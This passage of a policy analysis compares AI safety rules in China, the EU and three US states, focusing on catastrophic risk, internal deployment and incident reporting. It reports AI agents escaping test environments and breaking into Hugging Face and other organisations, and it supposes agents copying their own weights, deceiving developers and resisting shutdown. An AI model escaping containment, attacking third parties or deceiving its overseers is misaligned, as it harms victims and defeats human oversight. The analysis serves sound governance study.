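- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish the weights once the model passes the relevant safety assessments.
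- **L2:** the model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but not the best models available only through controlled services. DeepSeek must analyse how close the risk is to its red lines, apply safeguards and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **L3:** the model matches or exceeds those controlled models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it finds, and records internally, a sufficient safety margin below the red line.

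Testing without filters is a sensible precaution, and companies can file a chatbot without it. The tiers are more questionable because they depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor had already published a model that could help a novice make a weapon, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would still be L1. DeepSeek could reply that its model would add little danger when a stronger one is freely available, but as each company publishes stronger weights, the level that counts as ordinary rises for all of them.

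DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin, and the committee consists mainly of company staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu questions whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

It isn't clear how much Chinese regulation influenced the policy. The ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum in China's research ethics rules. But the four risk areas and the description of loss of control closely resemble those in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Foreign rules may have influenced what DeepSeek tests at least as much as Chinese rules did.

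### Could the filing system be extended?

Hogue-Spears argues that China could regulate dangerous models quickly because the filing system already exists. Companies know how to submit evidence before a launch, and officials can demand information about a model's data and safeguards. Moving from content tests to capability tests would need "no new legal theory", only standards for which models to review and what evidence companies must file. The government could then require extra disclosure about hacking ability, or a new review after a company retrains a model.

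This is plausible for public chatbots. TC260 could add tests for weapons and loss of control to a standard that companies already follow, and the regulator could reject the filing of any company that failed them. None of the authorities that investigated OpenAI in 2026 had a comparable checkpoint before release.

But the tests the government has prioritised so far are mostly about other risks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the authorities were building a safety benchmark for large models that covered problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Even testing for familiar problems is incomplete. In September a CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source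 components and the strength of models' safeguards, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (央广网, 2026), a report on China National Radio's website. Capability tests need specialists in fields such as virology and hacking, and building such teams takes a regulator longer than changing a standard.

New tests would not change the scope of the filing system either. A model that a company uses only for its own research would remain outside the system until the government amended the Interim Measures or made a new law. But the state can pressure developers in other ways. Hogue-Spears reports that in mid-2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. By October, the government had proposed export controls on top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's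 proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

Export controls could stop a company from publishing the weights of its strongest models online, where anyone abroad can download them. That would limit misuse, but export controls are meant to restrict who gets a technology, so they would not require the company to contain the model during its own tests.

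A new Chinese law could address loss of control. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and said China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said the government was speeding up AI legislation. The law would set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system and require developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, as Phoenix reported in *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). To reduce the burden on companies, the government also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try out new products under supervision.

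If "the whole life of an AI system" includes models that never leave the company, the law could close the largest gap in the Interim Measures. To do so, it would also have to state which events inside a laboratory count as incidents and give inspectors a way to find incidents that a company does not report.

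## The EU AI Act: rules for general-purpose models and their limits

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for catastrophic risks and reduce them. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But the act began as a product law, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model used only inside the company that built it.

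### How general-purpose models got into the act

The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, borrowed its structure from EU product safety law. Under that law, a toy maker decides what a toy is for, checks that it meets the rules for such toys, and puts it on sale. The draft likewise sorted AI systems by intended purpose, meaning the use the developer describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk and had to meet detailed requirements, while a spam filter had almost none.

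This structure did not suit a model with thousands of uses that its developer never described. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers eventually agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter depend on a model's capabilities rather than its intended purpose. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* reproduces, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. It leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

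The rules for general-purpose models were added to the AI Act late, but they now take effect before much of the original law. In July 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, part of the same package as the proposal to relax parts of the GDPR. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

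### Which models count

The act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for the most capable ones. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train.

The stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51 (reprinted in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*), a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 116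 days to reach that total. The Commission puts the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions of euros.

Compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to evaluate. But it is a poor indicator of whether a model poses a particular danger. The EU developer in the earlier GDPR example, whose model could help someone make a biological weapon, might have needed far less compute if it trained mainly on scientific papers. The stricter duties would then not apply to its model unless the Commission designated it.

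The Commission can adjust the criteria as technology develops, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not present systemic risks, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the most advanced models, so the definition changes as the industry advances, much like DeepSeek's tiers for publishing weights. The fixed figure of 10^25 partly corrects for this, because an older model that can help with weapons stays above it. Raising the figure to keep up with the most advanced models would need care, because some dangerous models could fall below the new threshold.

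### What developers have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties for general-purpose models, which mostly concern documentation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces most of the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with both sets of duties.

| Question | All general-purpose models (Article 53) | Models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
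|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based | The same, if the model is above the compute threshold or the Commission designates it |
| Trigger | Placing the model on the market | Usually placing the model on the market, though developers must notify the Commission of such a model during development; a serious incident triggers a report |
| Duty | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure |
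| Power | The Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, order changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | The same |

Under Article 55, the developer of the biology model would have to test whether the model helps with weapons and reduce any risks found. The GDPR, NIS2 and the Chinese filing standard impose no direct duty to do this.

Article 55 is short and names no specific danger. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission approved in 2025. The chapter names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In August 2026, the Commission listed all four again in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*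 (2026) and added that the rules address the recent concern about AI acting outside human control.

A company that signs the code agrees to evaluate its model for these risks throughout the model's life, and to proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. The company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, but must justify them to the AI Office. Letting companies set their own criteria is a weakness the code shares with NIST's voluntary framework, but under the code the AI Office can challenge those criteria and ask for evidence.

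Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork in Article 53, unless their models have systemic risk. A Chinese developer such as DeepSeek has to meet the full set of duties if it offers an open-weight model with systemic risk in the EU. The Commission's power to order a withdrawal is much weaker for open-weight models, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

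The Act leaves a temporary gap for older models because developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Models that never leave the company

The public often cannot yet use the most capable models. METR found in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. California's frontier AI law expressly covers risks from internal use. The AI Act has no such provision, and its scope depends on product-law terms such as "placing on the market".

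In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter of a legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) examines the arguments for and against the act covering internal deployment. He concludes that it arguably covers most internal deployment but accepts that the question remains open.

The argument starts from the distinction between a model and an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as tools and an interface. An AI agent is therefore a system. Under Article 2(1), the act could apply to an internal system in four ways.

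| Wording in Article 2(1) | How it could cover internal use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Providers "putting into service" AI systems | The act's definition includes supply "for own use in the Union", so giving staff in an EU office access to an internal system could be enough | The phrase applies to systems, not directly to models |
| Providers "placing on the market" AI systems or general-purpose models | Other EU product rules treat use in a company's own business as commercial activity | It strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves little difference from putting into service |
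| Deployers located in the EU | A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, which can include the developer | Article 55 puts its duties on providers, not deployers |
| Providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output people use in the EU | A US developer could run an internal research agent at home and send the results to its European staff | It depends on where people use the output |

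These arguments work best for systems, but the duties on catastrophic risk apply to models. Pistillo extends the arguments to models using Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble. Under this recital, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. If OpenAI gave employees in an EU office a coding agent built on an unreleased model, the model would count as placed on the market even though no customer could buy it.

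Recital 97 also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives a further condition, that the model must not have systemic risk. Pistillo does not quote this condition, but it helps his argument considerably because it excludes the most capable models from the exemption.

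The argument's weak point is its heavy reliance on the recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that same principle to reject a broad reading of another recital. Article 2(1) covers developers that put systems into service or place models on the market, but it does not mention putting models into service. A developer could argue that lawmakers omitted this deliberately. Pistillo replies that the act would then, strangely, cover an internal tool built on a narrow model but not one built on the company's most capable model.

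### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models from the Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company specifically developed them and put them into service. The AI Omnibus kept this wording, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An AI company might argue that nearly everything it does internally is research and therefore exempt.

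Pistillo thinks this reading ignores the words "specifically" and "sole". A model that a company uses for its research, its legal department and later its customers has several purposes. Under Recital 25, other AI systems also remain subject to the act even if people use them for research. The recital treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research, and exempts it only until the company puts the resulting model or system into service or places it on the market.

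The act does not define either kind of research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. In REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve its production. He draws two tests from this, the scale of the research and its purpose.

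Under these tests, a small model that researchers train to deceive, in order to study deception under controlled conditions, would probably be exempt, as would a model built only to understand how neural networks compute their answers. Research to make training more efficient or to improve a commercial model's abilities would not be exempt.

Neither test is fully convincing. Scale is a poor guide to whether research is scientific, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. Purpose is hard to establish in a company, where a discovery made out of curiosity may improve the next product. The GDPR's preamble also supports a broader meaning of scientific research, which includes technological development and privately funded research. A court could prefer the comparison with the GDPR to the one with chemicals.

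The exemption's wording creates another difficulty, because it covers AI systems *or* models built solely for scientific research. A company could build a specialised research agent around a general-purpose model and claim that the agent is exempt even though the model is not. Pistillo leaves this possibility open. It could matter a great deal, because the agent may be more dangerous than the model alone.

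Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. On Pistillo's reading, this exemption ends when internal deployment begins, so a company can train and test a new model without coming under the act, but cannot use it for months in its daily work and still call this testing. If a court instead decided that only a public release ends the exemption, a company could avoid the act indefinitely by never releasing the model.

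These exemptions also don't remove a developer's duties for a model the act already covers. Article 55 requires the developer to address systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of such a model, and the code extends the risk assessment to the period before release. The act is harder to apply to a model that the company never releases.

### Why automated AI research depends on the answer

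One of the most valuable uses of an unreleased model is building the next one. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, for example, made Google's AI training more efficient, including the training of the models behind AlphaEvolve itself. OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pistillo wrote in May 2026 that full automation was not yet feasible but that models were taking on longer and harder research tasks.

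AI systems might improve their successors faster than people can understand, audit or control them. If a model introduced a hidden flaw into its successor, testing the successor at release might come too late. The code of practice covers part of this danger by listing the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must examine.

Article 2(6) was presumably meant to protect science, but an AI system built solely to do AI research could appear to qualify for its exemption. Pistillo's distinction between scientific and product-oriented research rules out the exemption in most cases, because companies automate AI research mainly to make better products. Without that distinction, the act would exempt a system that designs new chatbots while regulating a homework chatbot built on a powerful model.

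Even on the narrow reading of the act, the AI Office would learn something about internal research. A signatory has to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk that it releases. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models, and how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But the company is only describing its plans, and it does so when it releases a model. Between releases, it could run a stronger research model without testing it for the AI Office.

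### The Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act

The July 2026 intrusion is a difficult first test of these provisions because OpenAI says an unreleased research model was the main driver. The duty to report a serious incident is usually read as starting only when a company places a model on the market, so it would not apply to that model, as The Next Web noted when OpenAI published its technical report.

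Pistillo's analysis gives the Commission a partial reply. OpenAI could not easily rely on Article 2(6), since it would have to show that it built a highly capable general-purpose model solely for science. Article 2(8) is a better defence, because the agents were taking part in an evaluation, and measuring a model's capabilities before anyone uses it is an ordinary example of testing. On Pistillo's reading, that defence would fail if OpenAI's staff were already using the same model for other work. The Commission would also need a connection to the EU, such as employees there having access to the model.

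Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions. The agents' accidental escape fits that exception badly, even though they attacked real servers. The act defines such testing as a way to gather data outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and OpenAI meant its test to stay inside one.

The Commission may have an easier argument if it focuses on models already on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion. If OpenAI had already released it in the EU, the company had to assess and reduce the systemic risks from its development and use. The Commission could argue that OpenAI violated that duty by running the model with weakened safeguards in a poorly isolated test environment. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count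 as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The same argument could apply to Anthropic if the Claude models that entered three organisations were versions already on the market.

Even if the act clearly covers a model, the intrusion may not count as a serious incident. The act's definition requires death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Copying private code from an AI platform does not obviously meet any of these criteria. A breach of fundamental rights law is more plausible if the agents reached personal data.

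The code of practice is clearer. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including attacks and a model copying its own weights elsewhere, within five days of learning that their model was involved. OpenAI had evidence of its agents' involvement by 20 July and announced it the next day, so it would have met this deadline.

An earlier warning would have been more useful. In late May and on 27 June, OpenAI had signs that agents were escaping their environment, but no serious harm had yet followed, and a reporting duty that depends on harm does not require a report at that stage. A company could also stay silent about an agent that resists shutdown, as long as staff stop it before it damages anything. Extending the duty to near misses would fix this, but the AI Office would then have to separate important warnings from many minor failures.

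### Powers that did not exist before

The European Commission can evaluate models itself rather than rely on what companies choose to report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, explains how it will use this power. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

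This goes much further than the access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research. They had to accept the company's limits on their investigation, but an independent expert working for the Commission would not. The Commission also has to consider whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months, which protects against bias but may exclude some of the few people with relevant experience.

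In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and preliminary evidence that the company has broken the act. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market, but its wording is broad enough to allow other measures, so the Commission might try to halt a dangerous internal test. However, if the act does not cover the model being tested, there is no infringement and the Commission cannot meet the evidence requirement. The dispute about internal deployment therefore affects this emergency power as well as companies' duties.

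The maximum fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional violations. This avoids the need to prove intent, the main obstacle in computer crime law. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a company could not escape a case by opening an office in a different EU country, which is how the Garante lost its authority over OpenAI.

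### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers took effect about three weeks after the main attack on Hugging Face. By then, Anthropic had also disclosed intrusions by its own models, and these incidents were obvious first cases for the AI Office to examine.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies partly on reporting by Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said they cover security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. The requests also cover external evaluation and how companies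 monitor the use of their models.

Virkkunen was speaking to the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission called a special meeting of the panel that day to discuss incidents of loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. These topics are closer to the concerns about catastrophic risk than anything in the privacy and cybersecurity cases. The panel can also formally alert the AI Office to a model, and the Commission may then apply the stricter duties to that model even if it falls below the compute threshold.

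On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc reported that proceedings could open in December but might slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its request for more detail about the breaches and whether they affected any organisations in the EU.

Opening proceedings would not settle whether the act covers internal tests. The companies would have at least 21 days to answer any preliminary findings, and could challenge a fine before the EU's courts. OpenAI could also object that the attack happened before the Commission had the power to impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor containment had continued after 2 August, or if either company had given it misleading information in reply to its requests, which can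 lead to a fine on its own.

The Commission may therefore be tempted to pursue the easiest violation and leave the question of scope unresolved. A settlement could still improve how the two companies contain their tests, but other developers would learn little from it about their duties for unreleased models. The Commission could help them sooner by stating in its guidelines when internal use counts as putting a system into service. The guidelines would not bind the courts, but companies would know what the AI Office expected.

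The AI Office has a small staff for this work. In June 2026 it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. This is a substantial increase, but the office must supervise developers in several countries, and evaluating a single model's hacking ability can require scarce specialists.

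Internal incidents are the hardest for a small office to find, because no customer sees them. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations. An employee who had seen agents escape in May could now use it, but whether the office could act would depend on which model was involved and what the company had been using it for.

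## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws specifically about catastrophic risk from frontier models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. All three expressly cover a developer's internal use of its models, so they avoid the EU's dispute over internal deployment. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and according to a state official, it did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion.

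### What the laws require

The three laws share most of their definitions and duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

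| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research is exempt | The same as California |
| Safety plan | Large developers must write, publish and follow one | The same | The same, from 2028 |
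| Internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Similar to New York |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
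| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety plans and audits a year later |

The compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so the supercomputer that would take 116 days to reach the EU figure would take more than three years to reach this one. A small but dangerous biology model is even more likely to fall below the higher threshold. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions, but cannot change them itself.

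A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still report incidents, but it faces no fine under these laws for failing to do so, because the penalties apply only to large developers.

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

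- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This explicitly covers both catastrophic misuse and loss of control. But the laws exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. The developer of a model that explains how to make a pathogen could argue that every step was already in a textbook. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California lawmakers, notes that a frontier model, unlike a search engine, can combine scattered information and guide a user through it. The statutes leave open whether the exclusion applies despite that difference.

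### Safety plans and the power to enforce them

A large developer's safety plan, which the laws call a frontier AI framework, must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased weights. The company chooses its own risk thresholds, as under NIST's voluntary framework, so it could release a model that gives real help with a weapon and still comply. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since the plan must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while in California and Illinois it need only describe how the company "approaches" it.

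The duty to follow the plan is still useful because it makes voluntary promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. If such a complaint is justified, California's attorney general can now seek a penalty. However, the laws let a company weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

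The plan must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. State officials receive regular, confidential summaries of internal risk assessments, which include information about unreleased models that European officials may have no clear right to demand. But they receive only summaries, and the laws give them no express power to inspect the models themselves.

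They also have no express power to stop a dangerous test. The main sanction is a civil penalty, which the attorney general has to seek in court. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company making just over $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

New York and Illinois add a requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. But the statement only identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges.

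### What counts as a critical safety incident

Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same four clauses:

1. **Weights:** somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. **Loss of control:** the developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
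4. **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Press summaries can make the reporting threshold sound higher than it is. Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review article describes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. It omits the clauses on model weights and loss of control, under which one injury is enough. If an agent escaped from a test, disrupted a hospital's systems and injured a single patient, the developer would have to report it. The summary is right about property damage, which must exceed $1 billion unless another clause applies.

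SB 53 has a second, slightly wider definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Under this definition, the theft of weights counts even if it only damages property. The definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not add to what the company must report.

### An intrusion that costs $10 million

Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and break into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the other company spends $10 million on repairs.

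The clauses on weights and loss of control do not apply without an injury, even if the agents copied their own weights to the victim's servers and the developer has plainly lost control. The catastrophe clause requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised, which is hard to say when the $10 million in damage is 1% of the amount in the definition. A lawyer could still argue that the agents created a billion-dollar risk and that the $10 million was part of the resulting harm.

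The clause's remaining requirement is that the model deceive its developer, so escaping through a software flaw is not enough. Agents that deleted records of their activity or gave staff false reports would meet that requirement. The exception for evaluations probably would not help the developer, because a hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the company that runs it.

Materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. Agents that can hide from their developer while attacking third parties arguably demonstrate it. However, the developer makes the first judgment and has an incentive to decide that nothing reportable happened. The intrusion is therefore reportable only if the agents deceived their developer, and even then the company could dispute it.

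The attack on Hugging Face raised the same question. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) thought the answer "far from clear". Alabama has demanded any notes the agents made on escaping OpenAI's constraints. If such notes exist, they could strengthen the case for applying the deception clause.

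### Why near misses matter

An event that does little damage can show how a disaster might happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 500 escapes by AI agents leads to a catastrophe. After 80 escapes, there is still about an 85% chance that none has caused one. An authority that hears only about catastrophes would probably have received no reports, and could not tell this situation from one in which agents never escape.

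Reports of the escapes themselves would show which flaws agents exploit, which monitoring tools detect the escapes and how quickly staff respond. Other developers could then fix the same flaws. California eventually learned of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI from the company's answers to the attorney general, not from incident reports under SB 53. LawAI also argues that mandatory reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, and that observing real incidents can help resolve disagreements about the risks.

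Older industries have decades of experience with incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries to examine near-miss reports, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. US aviation uses all three. Operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents, while pilots can report other near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

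There are good reasons to limit mandatory reporting. Reports of every harmless failure would swamp an emergency office that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, and companies can apply a test based on injury more easily than one based on danger. But unauthorised entry into someone else's computers is also a fairly objective test. Requiring companies to report such entry, and letting them report smaller failures voluntarily, would cover the $10 million intrusion without covering every case of an agent disobeying instructions.

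New York may be able to create such a duty without a new statute. The RAISE Act allows the office that administers it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. This power would mean little if the office could never ask for more than the Act's four clauses require, though a developer could object that the legislature chose those clauses deliberately. California's emergency office has no comparable power. Starting in January 2027, it must publish annual summaries of reported incidents, and the first could contain almost none.

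### What California gave up between SB 1047 and SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill was much stronger than SB 53, the law California later adopted. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. SB 53 lost several provisions between July 2025 and its final vote in September.

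| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to do it | Developers must disclose whether they can | Not mentioned |
| Incidents without harm | Some had to be reported | Some had to be reported | Only certain deception by a model |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
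| Who could update the scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

SB 1047 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties. It would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a developer. If the computing for a training run cost $1 billion, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

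SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to report the $10 million intrusion. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report certain events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Agents that break out of a test and attack a third party fit that description well, even if the damage is modest.

Supporters of SB 1047 thought voluntary promises were too weak for a danger of this size. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* called the bill a strong framework against loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Opponents thought the bill would hold back useful research. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, argued that the shutdown requirement would hurt open-weight development, since nobody can switch off downloaded copies.

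In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models, although smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules to rest on more evidence. His point about small models is good, but it does little to justify SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and limits most duties to companies with high revenue.

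SB 53's supporters included Anthropic, labour groups and organisations concerned with AI safety. They wanted the law to require the safety plans that leading companies already published. The expert group had compared the problem to tobacco companies concealing what they knew about cancer. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted amendments. Industry groups often argued that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies and that Congress should set any rules.

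According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. One change limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause harm, so the gap in near-miss reporting was at least partly a deliberate concession. A defender could reply that enacting a modest law is better than having the governor veto a strong one. The final version passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

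New York made similar concessions. The original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amendments then brought the act closer to California's law and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

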